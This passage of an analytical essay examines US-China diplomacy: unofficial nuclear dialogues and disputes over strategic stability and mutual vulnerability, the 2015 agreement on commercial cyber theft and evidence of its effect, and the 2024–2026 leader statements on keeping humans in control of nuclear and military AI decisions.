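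Reaching a common understanding of such terms took four or five years. Other groups worked on the same problem. A committee of the US National Academies and its Chinese counterparts published a bilingual glossary of nuclear security in 2008, and the five NPT nuclear-weapon states, led by China, produced their own in 2015. Santoro (2022), in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, thinks this work improved the discussions considerably, although experts still disagreed about some terms and never defined others.

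This is good evidence for the weaker claim, that the mismatch slows talks. The participants took nearly a third of a 15-year series to be able to discuss the issues properly. But much of that time went to translation and basic concepts, which would have caused trouble whatever the order of the agenda.

The participants disagreed directly about whether to build confidence from the top down or the bottom up, as the two militaries had done in their maritime safety talks. According to Roberts, the Chinese side argued in the early meetings that working-level cooperation can do harm if leaders do not yet have confidence in each other.

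They cited their own experience as proof. In the 1990s, American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories began a programme of technical exchanges, the kind of narrow, practical work that Americans recommend. The American side ended it in 1998 amid allegations in Congress that China had stolen nuclear secrets. Chinese scientists who had tried the step-by-step approach became suspects in an espionage scandal. Whether or not the allegations were true, people who remembered this had a reason unrelated to culture for wanting political cover before starting technical work.

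### What strategic stability covers

The term "strategic stability" caused the most trouble. The Americans used it narrowly, to cover only nuclear crises and arms races. Many Chinese participants wanted the talks to include how the United States would accommodate a rising China. Some suspected that Americans who wanted "stability" were trying to keep China from rising further.

The difference affected what officials thought they were being asked to discuss. Santoro and Gromoll report that when President Obama invited China to official talks on strategic stability, Chinese participants said they did not fully understand what Washington wanted to talk about. Military talks in 2017 had a similar problem, as each side rejected the scope the other proposed.

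However, Chinese experts did not all use the broad meaning of strategic stability. Yao says the Chinese use the term for the general balance of military power, which is wider than the American meaning but much narrower than all of foreign policy. Li defines it as having no incentive to use nuclear weapons or to enter a nuclear arms race, which is almost word for word the American definition.

The American side was sometimes the less precise one. According to Santoro, Washington used the term widely but never defined it in an official document. Roberts reports that some Chinese experts blamed this for Beijing's refusal to join official talks. They said the Americans had invited China to discuss a general idea, and the Chinese had wanted to know exactly what it meant. That may have been an excuse, but it reverses the usual description of the two sides.

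By the last few meetings, Chinese participants were warming to the American meaning. The Trump administration was by then dropping the term.

The Chinese side also said that trust had to come before openness about its forces, while the Americans said that openness would create trust. Several Chinese participants later suggested that they might find inspections under a narrow, negotiated agreement easier to accept than a general demand for transparency. Li similarly objects that transparency is a means of reaching stability and should not be the goal of a dialogue. On this issue, the Americans argued for a broad principle, while some of the Chinese experts preferred specific arrangements.

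### The dispute over mutual vulnerability

In almost every meeting, the Chinese side asked for some sign that Washington accepted mutual vulnerability, the condition in which each country could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. They believed the United States was seeking "absolute security", meaning the ability to attack China without suffering nuclear retaliation.

The Chinese experts' main concern was American missile defence. American officials said that their defences were meant for small attacks by countries such as North Korea and could not stop a large Chinese one. Chinese experts replied that a country that will not strike first can retaliate only with the weapons that survive an attack, and that even limited defences might stop those.

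Suppose China has 100 missiles that can reach the United States, an American first strike would destroy 90 of them, and American defences can stop ten. If China struck first with all 100, 90 would get through. But if it retaliated with the ten that survived an American strike, none would. The real figures are uncertain, and American experts thought some Chinese fears about American interceptors were far-fetched. But the example shows why an assurance about large attacks did not reassure Beijing, since the same defences could still stop a small retaliatory strike.

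Senior Americans in the talks readily conceded that mutual vulnerability with China was an "objective fact", but said no president could announce it to Congress, the public and allies such as Japan. Some American policymakers also feared that China's party leaders would take such a statement as weakness and act more boldly in a crisis, assuming that nuclear risk would hold the United States back. Washington would go no further than speaking of strategic stability with China, which the Chinese side seemed to accept, up to a point, as a tacit admission of mutual vulnerability.

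Yao lists the need to accept "a certain degree of mutual vulnerability" among the points of consensus. Roberts, who was responsible for nuclear and missile defence policy at the Pentagon under Obama, writes that the United States never answered China's question. Both can be right, since Yao describes what the participants came to think and Roberts describes government policy. But a Chinese participant who reported a consensus to Beijing might well have made it seem that Washington had moved further than it had, much as happened later with the Bali meeting.

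Li proposed an exchange of assurances instead of a declaration. The United States would assure China that it did not intend to undermine China's ability to retaliate, and China would assure the United States that it did not intend to match the size of the American arsenal. Both assurances are statements of principle, but each addresses the other country's main worry. The exchange would be harder to arrange now than when Li wrote in 2020, because China's build-up has made its assurance less believable to Americans.

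The dispute continued after the series ended. In March 2024 Chinese and American experts held their first in-person Track 2 nuclear talks since the pandemic. Liu (2024), a researcher at a state-affiliated institute in Beijing, reported that earlier understandings were eroding. He wrote that the Americans thought stability depended on keeping the present balance of forces and seemed unwilling to accept that both countries needed a secure ability to retaliate. Chinese scholars inferred that Washington might one day consider or threaten a pre-emptive strike.

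### Why the Americans stopped paying

American officials had always said Track 1.5 could not replace official talks. In 2006 Presidents George W. Bush and Hu Jintao had agreed to a nuclear dialogue, but the agreement led only to the 2008 seminar. By 2013 the Obama administration had been waiting two years for an answer to its invitation. Chinese participants said Beijing would agree when conditions were ripe, without saying what those conditions were. Later some of them argued that official talks were unnecessary because the unofficial ones worked so well.

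Washington tried to encourage official talks by reserving its briefing on its 2010 nuclear policy review for an official meeting. Beijing declined the briefing. It also declined an official technical briefing on an American missile defence system in South Korea, although it complained about the system constantly. Chinese participants accepted a briefing on the same system at a Track 1.5 meeting and asked detailed questions. Evidently the information interested them, and their government objected to the official setting.

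Many of the Chinese experts wanted official talks. After Obama and Xi met in California in 2013, a number of them said they would recommend accepting the American offer, and by the middle of the decade several said so openly. Roberts writes that the Communist Party rejected their apparently unanimous advice. One Chinese participant told the Americans that Beijing "was not listening to us".

So the obstacle was a decision by the leadership, which experts who had learned to work with Americans could not change. This fits the Council on Geostrategy's description of Chinese negotiators as having little freedom to depart from their instructions. It also means that better preparation or a shared vocabulary could have had only a limited effect.

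The series deteriorated from 2017. In 2018 the Chinese side postponed the Beijing meeting, citing new American sanctions on the Chinese military's equipment department and its head. No officers from the missile force attended the Hawaii meeting in 2019. The American sponsor decided that year to suspend the series but gave the Chinese side until March 2020 to reschedule the Beijing meeting. The Chinese side did not reschedule it. This probably explains why American accounts date the end to 2019 and Yao dates it to early 2020.

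The two sides mostly agree on why the talks stopped. The Chinese organisers had not held their meetings, their participants had become less senior, and 15 years of talks had not produced an official dialogue. Roberts adds that US officials felt they had to carry out their threat to stop. Yao and Li put more weight on American behaviour, reporting that visas had become harder to get, border officials had harassed some Chinese participants, and the US government had imposed sanctions on organisations that normally took part.

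Each side also thought the other had failed to act on what it heard. The Americans concluded that Chinese leaders would rather keep a grievance than resolve it, and the Chinese were disappointed that American policy on first use had not changed. Roberts partly concedes the Chinese complaint, writing that US policy had not adapted to what American experts learned. He still considers the dialogue a success, but Lewis Dunn, another American participant, was less satisfied because the meetings kept returning to the same complaints instead of building on points of agreement.

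The end of the talks left fewer people on each side who understood the other's thinking, just as China's arsenal began to grow quickly. Tong Zhao argues in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (2026) that widening gaps in perception, rather than deliberate strategy, increasingly shape the nuclear relationship.

### Nuclear talks in 2026

At the NPT review conference in New York in April 2026, France, which chaired the regular meetings of the five nuclear-weapon states, tried to put both kinds of work on one agenda. It proposed that the five discuss measures to reduce strategic risks, a halt to producing material for weapons, the nuclear test ban treaty and strategic stability. The conference ended without agreement on a final document, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). In July China tested another missile in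 the Pacific.

Washington and Beijing were also talking quietly about a much narrower subject, the US allegation that China carried out a nuclear explosion equivalent to ten tons of explosive in June 2020, which would violate the test ban treaty. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) describes American press reports of these talks. According to the reports, the Trump administration had considered reciprocal visits to test sites, and China had proposed reciprocal visits to weapons laboratories. Senior Chinese officials denied having proposed any visits.

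If the reports were accurate, Beijing had suggested something very like the laboratory exchanges that went badly in the 1990s, without first obtaining a general promise. The denial makes this a poor case to rely on. In October, officials from the five nuclear-weapon states met in New York, but none of the governments said publicly what they had discussed. The same week, an American official repeated the accusation at a public event at the United Nations, and several diplomats found this confrontational.

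Unofficial contacts also continued. In November the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, took former senior US officials to Beijing to discuss how to prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The two sides can discuss this without revealing how many missiles they have or promising not to strike first.

A week later, on 19 November, Xi, Trump and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. The text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), commits them to "maintaining strategic stability" without defining the term. The last of its four points repeats Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement on nuclear war and announces a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)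 reports that the leaders set no timetable. Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply.

China hosted the meeting, but the declaration contains no promise about first use, which China has been asking for since the 1990s. The subject of the new dialogue, risk reduction, sounds like an American priority, but the dialogue includes none of the practical measures the United States has been asking for over the same period.

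Xi may have made one concession. In his published remarks in Shenzhen, he called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons but, as the Arms Control Association points out, did not repeat China's demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins arms control talks. China has long made this demand, though it has changed the terms several times. In 1982 it asked them to halve their arsenals, and by 1995 it also wanted them to give up missile defences and join a no-first-use pledge.

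Beijing may have kept making the demand in private. Trump told Fox News that morning that when he asked China to stop building nuclear weapons, the Chinese side asked whether he would cut the American arsenal by 2,000. By his account, Beijing answered a general American request with a specific number.

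## Cyber talks and the 2015 agreement on commercial theft

The two governments got further on computer hacking than they have on nuclear weapons. In September 2015 they agreed that neither would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. They also set up a ministerial dialogue and a hotline for handling requests for help against cybercrime. China had suspended the official cyber talks 16 months earlier and had not obtained the general code of conduct it wanted.

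### A code of conduct and a specific complaint

In September 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the UN General Assembly a draft code for state behaviour online. The *International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2011) consists of eleven pledges that any state could adopt voluntarily. States would respect each other's sovereignty and would not commit hostile acts online or spread "information weapons", which the code does not define. They would also help curb information that incites terrorism or separatism, or that undermines other countries' "political, economic and social stability".

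Washington could hardly accept that last pledge, because a government could use it to demand that another country shut down a critical news site. Another pledge would have barred states from using their core technologies and "other advantages" to weaken other countries' control over their own networks. The United States had most of those advantages, since American companies made much of the software and equipment that Chinese networks ran on. A general promise would therefore have restrained the United States, the stronger side, more than China, as it would have with surveillance flights near China's coast.

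China and its partners submitted a revised code in January 2015. *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (McKune, 2015) compares the 2011 and 2015 versions for the Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group that studies censorship and surveillance. The 2011 version made freedom of information subject to national laws. The 2015 version referred instead to an international human rights treaty, but quoted mainly the restrictions that the treaty allows. It also included a demand that all states play the same role in governing the internet.

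McKune, a critic of the code, points out that its sponsors promoted broad principles in the General Assembly while seeking concrete results on conflict between states through bilateral talks and a UN group of experts. The code is therefore weak evidence of how Chinese officials would behave in a small meeting. They often cited the code as proof of good faith when other governments accused China of hacking.

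The Americans had the narrower aim of stopping Chinese hackers from breaking into American companies and passing what they found to Chinese competitors. They distinguished this from spying on governments, which they regarded as something all states do. But *Getting to Yes with China in Cyberspace*, a RAND study (Harold, Libicki and Cevallos 2016), points out that the distinction does not come from international law and that not every country accepts it. It also suits the American economy better than the Chinese one, in which the state and big companies are closely tied. The American demand was specific, but Beijing could not accept it without also accepting a new principle about which kinds of spying are legitimate.

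### The working group, 2013–14

In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant linked a Chinese military unit to more than 100 intrusions since 2006. Two months later, Secretary of State John Kerry announced that the United States and China would form a working group on cyber issues. Robert Hormats, another senior State Department official, told Reuters (2013) that dialogue should be "a means to an end", and that the end was "ending these practices".

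Civilian and military officials met in Washington on 8 July. *China, US hold talks on cyber security*, a China Daily report (Chen, 2013), quotes the American coordinator, Christopher Painter, as saying that the two sides had discussed "norms of behavior in cyberspace" and that both had made "practical proposals". If so, the Americans were already discussing general rules, and the Chinese had brought practical proposals as well as principles. But neither government published its proposals, and Painter had reason to describe the first meeting favorably if he wanted the talks to continue. According to the Arms Control Association, the two sides agreed to meet again by the end of the year.

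By then the American complaint had become harder to press. In June Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had begun releasing documents about American spying, including on targets in China. American officials still maintained that they did not steal secrets for companies, but fewer people were inclined to listen.

On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese officers with hacking five companies and a trade union. All six victims were either business partners of Chinese companies or their opponents in trade disputes. Harold and colleagues note that the charges mostly described the theft of emails, cost figures and information about legal cases, with little theft of inventions.

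China suspended the working group the same day. Xinhua's *China suspends cyber working group activities with US* (2014) reports that Qin Gang, then a foreign ministry spokesman, blamed an American "lack of sincerity". In a statement titled *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014), Qin also said that Washington had based the charges on "deliberately fabricated facts". Kerry went to Beijing in July hoping to revive the talks, but FCW's *No thawing of cyber tensions on Kerry's Beijing trip* (2014) reports that he failed.

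American officials brought hacking charges because the cyber talks were producing little, and Beijing ended the talks in response. Beijing had also stopped nuclear talks over a grievance, but that grievance was about arms sales to Taiwan, a separate matter from nuclear risk, while hacking was the subject of the cyber talks.

### What Chinese experts told RAND

In May 2015 Harold and colleagues went to Beijing to ask officials, military officers and scholars what it would take to restart negotiations. Many of them were angry about the charges. One senior figure said the United States should beg forgiveness on its knees, as the German chancellor Willy Brandt had done in Warsaw. Others suggested getting round the problem by starting a new dialogue under a different name.

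The RAND team concluded that Americans tend to build principles from practice, while Chinese officials tend to start from principles and work toward practice. Several interviewees asked whether the principles behind the code of conduct could be a basis for international rules. One thought that if the two countries agreed to trust each other more, they would naturally agree about North Korean hacking. He also wanted to control intentions before activities, and activities before weapons.

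This is unusually direct support for the common description of the two sides. But the same interviews suggest a simpler reason for the general talk. Chinese negotiators may well have talked about trust because they were there to discuss a US complaint and had no demands of their own. Almost none of the interviewees could name anything specific that China wanted from the United States on cyber issues, and one put the subject among Washington's top five concerns about the relationship but outside Beijing's top ten.

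The Americans then proposed that neither country attack the other's critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. Neither would spy on those systems either, because spying is hard to distinguish from preparing an attack. The two countries would also agree on a way to establish who was behind an intrusion.

Interviewees from every group welcomed the ban on attacks. They were less comfortable with the ban on spying but did not reject it. The hardest part was identifying the culprit. The Chinese experts thought that only the United States could catch the other side cheating, so an equal promise would constrain China more. They liked the idea of American help in tracing intrusions, and several said a meaningful deal would be difficult until China got better at tracing them.

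These Chinese experts readily discussed specific measures that were put to them, without first asking for a statement of principles. They hesitated over unequal power and the difficulty of checking compliance. However, they were not negotiating for their government.

An older unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese think tanks had moved much more slowly. Over nine rounds of cyber talks between December 2009 and February 2015, the two sides' positions hardly changed. The Chinese participants raised questions of definition, such as what counts as a cyberweapon, but would not discuss whether commercial theft was legitimate.

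### Four weeks before a state visit

As late as the summer of 2015, both governments still spoke in general terms. At their annual dialogue, US Secretary of State John Kerry and Chinese State Councillor Yang Jiechi each mentioned a code of conduct, but neither gave details, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

The United States had meanwhile prepared to threaten sanctions. In April President Obama had signed an order allowing the government to freeze the property of people and companies behind serious hacking. On 30 August, less than four weeks before Xi was due at the White House, American officials disclosed that they were drawing up sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party official in charge of domestic security, led a delegation to Washington from 9 to 12 September. On 16 September Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act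 of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. The two presidents announced the agreement on 25 September.

Nobody the RAND team had interviewed in May had predicted this, and neither had the team. In a postscript, Harold and colleagues suggest several reasons why Beijing might have signed:

- It may have expected to change nothing, since it had never admitted to commercial theft.
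- It may have feared sanctions, at a time when its stock market had just fallen sharply.
- It may have found that stolen designs were worth less than it had hoped.
- It may have wanted more control over freelance hackers at home.

The timing makes the threat of sanctions the most natural explanation, but the others could all be true too. The RAND team found no sign that Washington gave anything in return, apart from not imposing the sanctions.

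The speed of the deal is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim about the mismatch in negotiating styles. Years of talks about norms and trust had made no progress, but officials then settled a specific commitment in about a month, without first agreeing on the principles in China's code. Evidently a Chinese delegation can start with a specific American demand if its leaders have decided to meet it.

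### The terms

Both governments published the cyber text in almost the same words but surrounded it with different material. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) opens with a relationship based on "mutual respect and win-win cooperation" and lists cyber issues at item 48. The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) has no such opening.

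| Subject | What the two governments agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for help | To give timely answers, cooperate with investigations and report on their results | How many days an answer may take, and how far national law may limit cooperation |
| Commercial theft | Not to conduct it or knowingly support it | How to show that a government knew, or meant to help its companies |
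| Norms | To promote rules for state behaviour, and to create a group of senior experts | Which rules, beyond those in a UN report they both welcomed |
| Ministerial dialogue | To meet by the end of 2015 and twice a year afterwards, and to review the answers each side had given | What happens if one side's answers are poor |
| Hotline | To use it for problems that arise over requests | Who answers, when and in what language |

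The ban covers only government hacking that steals business secrets to give companies an advantage. Government hackers who copy navigation software from an aerospace company break the agreement if they give it to a state-owned aircraft maker to help it win customers, but not if they give it to their air force. The victim knows only that someone took the software, so it can't tell whether the theft broke the agreement. The ban also did not cover the hack of the US government's personnel office, discovered earlier that year, which many Americans found more alarming than any commercial theft.

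This central promise is a declaratory commitment, because the two governments set up no means of checking it. Beijing conceded little publicly by making it, since Xi had already condemned commercial hacking on the same trip. But the promise was much more precise than the code of conduct, and American officials could quote it if the hacking continued. China soon made a similar deal with Britain, and the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, reported that Germany planned one too. In November 2015 the leaders of the G20, the group of major economies, endorsed the rule.

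The arrangements for requests were closer to a confidence-building measure. If American investigators traced an intrusion to a computer in Shanghai, they could ask the Chinese police for its records. If no answer came, an official could raise the request on the hotline, and ministers could discuss it at their next meeting. Unlike the 1963 link between Washington and Moscow, the hotline was therefore for overdue responses rather than emergencies.

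The US attorney general and the secretary of homeland security led the American side of the dialogue, and an official of ministerial rank led the Chinese side. The Chinese participants included the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service whose hackers Washington later accused of breaking the agreement. The dialogue had met three times by the end of 2016. The following year the Trump administration replaced it with a broader one on law enforcement and cybersecurity.

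### What FireEye counted

The best-known evidence about the agreement's effect comes from FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye, an American security company that had bought Mandiant, studied 72 hacking groups that it believed were based in China or worked for Chinese state interests. It counted each time one of them broke into a victim's network. Its data came from investigations for clients, networks it monitored and its security products.

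Between early 2013 and mid-2016 FireEye found 262 such intrusions, 182 in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries. The number active in a month fell from more than 60 in February 2013 to a handful in the spring of 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reports a 90 per cent fall in two years, and that security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its promise.

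But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the September 2015 agreement. Intrusions dropped again shortly before Xi's visit, which FireEye thought might have been an attempt to avoid bad publicity. The agreement cannot have caused this decline, although it may have helped keep the numbers low.

The Justice Department's charges fit the timing better because they came in May 2014, just before the decline, and some American officials credited them for it. However, Xi was tightening central control over Chinese hacking in the same period. He took charge of a new leading group on internet security in February 2014, and his anti-corruption campaign made it riskier for officers to use military computers for private business. The main military reorganisation came only at the end of 2015, too late to have started the decline. FireEye thought all these things had contributed, along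 with public reports exposing Chinese hackers, the most famous of which was Mandiant's own.

Hackers may also have become better at hiding. Suppose a security company detects half of all intrusions and counts 60 out of 120. If it later counts six, there may have been only 12 intrusions, or there may still have been 120, with the company now detecting one in 20. FireEye saw one group replace its tools after a report exposed them, but it found no coordinated change in methods across the groups. Some hackers had moved on to other targets. NDTV reported that a researcher at the Russian security company Kaspersky Lab described a flurry of new spying on Russian agencies and technology firms.

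A more basic problem with using these figures to judge the agreement is that FireEye counted every kind of intrusion, including spying on governments and military contractors, which the agreement allowed. Its analysts acknowledged that they often could not tell such spying from commercial theft without knowing who would use the stolen data. In the nine months after the agreement, 13 of the groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. In April and May 2016, for example, three groups entered the networks of four companies that made semiconductors or the chemicals for them, but FireEye did not see them take anything. These cases show that Chinese hackers were still interested in foreign companies, but not that Beijing had violated the agreement.

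### Later American accusations

In *How the Next U.S. President Can Contain China in Cyberspace*, Knake and Segal (2016) saw little chance of resolving the problem before Obama left office and advised his successor to keep up the pressure.

In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China had gone well beyond the limits of the 2015 agreement. The US Trade Representative's office reported the same month that Chinese hacking for commercial gain was continuing. In December the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with stealing business secrets from companies in many countries, and said they had worked with the Ministry of State Security. The deputy attorney general said this violated China's commitment. Beijing denied the accusations, as it had denied earlier ones in 2014.

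By then the two countries were in a trade war, and commercial hacking was one of the official American reasons for the tariffs. The Trump administration therefore had an interest in finding that the theft had resumed, although the charges described particular intrusions in detail. Harold and colleagues had mentioned reports in late 2015 that the ministry might be taking over this work from the military. If so, part of the earlier fall in hacking may have reflected this handover.

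The gap in ability that worried the Chinese experts has probably narrowed. In 2022 Chinese investigators published a detailed accusation that the NSA had hacked a university in Xi'an. The third part of RAND's proposal would have given the two governments a shared way to settle such a dispute, but they still have none.

### Norms at the United Nations

In July 2015, a group of government experts, including Chinese and American ones, finished the UN report that both presidents welcomed. It contains eleven voluntary norms, including that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure and should respond to requests for help. The experts also recommended confidence-building measures, such as naming officials whom other countries can contact. They accepted that sovereignty applies to what states do online, as China wanted, and that international law does too, as the United States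 wanted. They gave China's proposed code of conduct one sentence, in which they "noted" it.

That consensus broke down in 2017, when a later group of experts failed to agree, partly over how the law of war applies to cyberattacks. Americans thought applying that law would limit what states could do, but Chinese experts had told the RAND team they feared it would make cyberwar legitimate.

China tried a different text in September 2020, Xinhua's *Global Initiative on Data Security* (2020). It starts with mutual respect and a "community with a shared future in cyberspace", but several of its proposals are specific. Companies should not build backdoors into their products and should promptly tell users about serious security flaws. States should not require their companies to store data collected abroad in their home country. China was responding to accusations that Washington was then making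 against Huawei and other Chinese companies. China could be specific when its own exports were at risk, though the initiative includes no way to verify these promises. Researchers at DigiChina, a Stanford University project, found that Chinese officials promoted it much less from 2021.

At the UN, two groups reaffirmed the eleven norms in 2021. In 2024 governments opened a worldwide directory of officials to contact about cyber incidents, a practical measure that the experts had recommended in 2015. In July 2025 they agreed to create a permanent forum, due to begin work in 2026. Russia has pressed for a binding treaty, while the United States and its allies have preferred to carry out the voluntary norms first.

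## Human control of weapons: the principle the AI talks produced

The AI talks began with a much broader purpose than the talks on hacking, in which Washington had a specific complaint and eventually got a specific promise. In November 2023 Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their governments would work together on AI safety and risk. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave this account a year later in the White House's *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a transcript of his answers to reporters. By then the two presidents had also agreed on a sentence about human control of nuclear weapons. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," Sullivan said.

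### Geneva, May 2024

At the Geneva talks on 14 May 2024, the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese delegation, although the ministry's arms control department usually negotiates on global AI governance. According to Geopolitechs, the delegation also included officials from the state planning commission, the internet and industry regulators, and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The American team included Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology.

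The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive", the Chinese were just as polite, and both wanted to continue. But in their readouts, the Americans also complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions. Geopolitechs took "misuse" to refer to surveillance, disinformation and human rights.

The two sides also differed over where to make rules. Chinese officials wanted the United Nations to be the main channel, with standards based on broad consensus. The Americans did not respond directly to this and seemed reluctant to talk about "rules" or "standards" at all.

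Neither government published a record of what its delegates said about extreme risks. The newsletter's author, a former international lawyer, had attended unofficial discussions in the preceding months and gives some idea of each side's concerns. American experts wanted to know whether China took seriously the danger that AI could help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and whether it would hold its developers to the same standards. Most of the Chinese experts cared more about China's right to develop AI and how far American export controls would go. Some thought China was already ahead on regulation, because its companies had to carry out safety evaluations while Congress had passed no comparable law. They had little confidence that Washington would regulate American companies.

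These differences probably explain why the two sides issued no joint text. A joint paragraph on misuse would have meant accusing Beijing, one on restrictions would have meant accusing Washington, and one on the United Nations would have committed the Americans to a forum they had not accepted. The two sides agreed only that AI brings both opportunities and risks and needs global governance. Geopolitechs called the meeting a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue" and, given how bad relations were, a success.

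The Geneva talks partly fit the usual description of the two sides. The Chinese delegation wanted a general framework, and the Americans treated the day as a specialist exchange about risk. But the Chinese side also had a concrete grievance, the chip controls, and the Americans avoided discussing rules.

### The sentence agreed in Lima

Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both presidents affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The readout presents both points as building on the Geneva dialogue and the two countries' support for each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations.

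The official Chinese summary made the same point about nuclear weapons, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, so outsiders can be fairly sure that both governments accepted it. China had never made such a statement before, according to a report from Lima on the American public radio station WUTC (2024).

It is only partly clear how the two sides agreed on the sentence. One reporter reminded Sullivan that China had recently refused to sign a text from a meeting in Seoul that, by the reporter's account, ruled out using AI in nuclear launches. The reporter asked whether Beijing had changed its mind, and Sullivan replied that he could not speak for Chinese decision-making. Another reporter assumed that the two sides had negotiated the sentence before the summit, and Sullivan did not disagree.

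If the reporter described the Seoul text correctly, Beijing probably did not object to the idea itself, since it accepted much the same idea soon afterwards. It may have preferred a promise between two equal powers to a document that other governments had drafted, or disliked something else in the text.

The sentence does not seem to have come out of the official talks either. Geopolitechs' account of Geneva does not mention control over nuclear launches, and its author thought that existing arms control forums could deal with AI in weapons. Beijing had suspended its nuclear talks with Washington that July over arms sales to Taiwan, so the two presidents agreed on a nuclear principle while their arms control officials were not meeting. The two governments evidently could agree on a short summit sentence with a much weaker relationship than they needed to hold a second round of talks.

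### What the sentence leaves open

A nuclear decision has several stages. Satellites and radars detect something, and software and analysts judge whether it is an attack. Staff then prepare options, a leader chooses one, and crews carry out the order. The Lima sentence covers only the leader's choice, and it does not define "human control" or "decision". A machine could strongly influence that choice without making it.

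Suppose an AI warning system detects 99 out of 100 real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, and a real attack comes on one day in a million. Over ten million days there would be ten attacks and about 1,000 false alarms, so roughly 99 per cent of the alarms would be false. A president who has ten minutes to respond, and knows only that the system catches 99 per cent of attacks, may well believe the alarm and order a launch. That launch would still meet the sentence's requirement that a human make the decision.

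Real warning centres compare several kinds of sensor, and in a crisis an attack becomes more likely, which makes an alarm more believable. But the example shows why early warning and the software that prepares a leader's options may matter more than who gives the final order. A rule about those stages would be much harder to negotiate, because each military would have to reveal something about how its warning system works, and neither could simply promise to do without computers.

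The two governments also did not agree on a way to verify the promise. Inspectors can count missiles, but they may not be able to tell whether a launch system requires human approval, and engineers can change the software after an inspection. Clinton and Jiang's 1998 promise not to aim missiles at each other's countries was similarly impossible for either side to verify.

The second Lima sentence, on military AI in general, applies to far more weapons than the first, but it rules out nothing because either government could describe any programme as prudent and responsible.

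### Shenzhen, November 2026

Two years later the American side announced a broader agreement. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November 2026 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Straits Times). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne quoted him giving three descriptions of the agreement that differ in meaning. In the table, "SI" stands for super intelligence.

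| Source of the wording | What it requires | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Lima readout, 2024 | Human control | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Bessent, first version | Humans "always be involved" | "Any military decisions that SI makes" |
| Bessent, second version | SI not "autonomous" | "Major military actions" |
| Bessent, third version | "A human being involved" | The launch of any "major military operation" |
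| Xi, in the Chinese account | AI always under human control | AI in general |

If a general approves an attack by 500 drones, which then spend six hours choosing their own targets, the attack satisfies Bessent's third version because a human was involved in launching it. It breaks the first because the drones make hundreds of military decisions with nobody involved. It breaks the second if the operation as a whole counts as autonomous. A ship's defence system that fires at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react would also break the first version, though perhaps not the other two.

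The verbs also differ, since a person can be "involved" in a decision just by being notified of it, but to control it they must at least be able to stop it.

Bessent's remarks in a television interview are the most detailed public account of what the leaders agreed, though it would be unfair to read them as closely as the text of a treaty. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

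### The Chinese account

In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This comes last in a list of areas for cooperation, after drugs, illegal migrants and telephone fraud. The article reports no agreement about military decisions and does not mention weapons in connection with AI.

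Xinhua's Chinese text is a little longer and includes a remark, missing from the English version, in which Trump names farm products, energy and super intelligence as areas for more cooperation. The Chinese writers used the White House's term, "super intelligence", when reporting Trump's words and their own, "artificial intelligence", when reporting Xi's. In both versions, the two sides agree on a separate matter, drawing up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability".

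Xi's line was not new either; he had used it in Washington in September, according to Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*. Xi may have repeated his standard line in Shenzhen, and the Americans took it as agreement to a point about weapons. Or the two presidents may have discussed military decisions and Beijing chose not to publish it, perhaps because "any military decisions" was more than its armed forces would accept. The public evidence does not show which happened.

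The positions were reversed in the dispute over Bali, where the Chinese participants believed the presidents had agreed on principles and the Americans did not. If the Shenzhen understanding ever matters, an American official may accuse Beijing of breaking a promise that Chinese readers have never seen.

### Where "minimum guardrails" came from

Some reports of the Shenzhen meeting described the outcome as "minimum guardrails" for AI. The phrase comes from an interview Trump gave to NBC, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The article quotes him as saying that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" and that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition".

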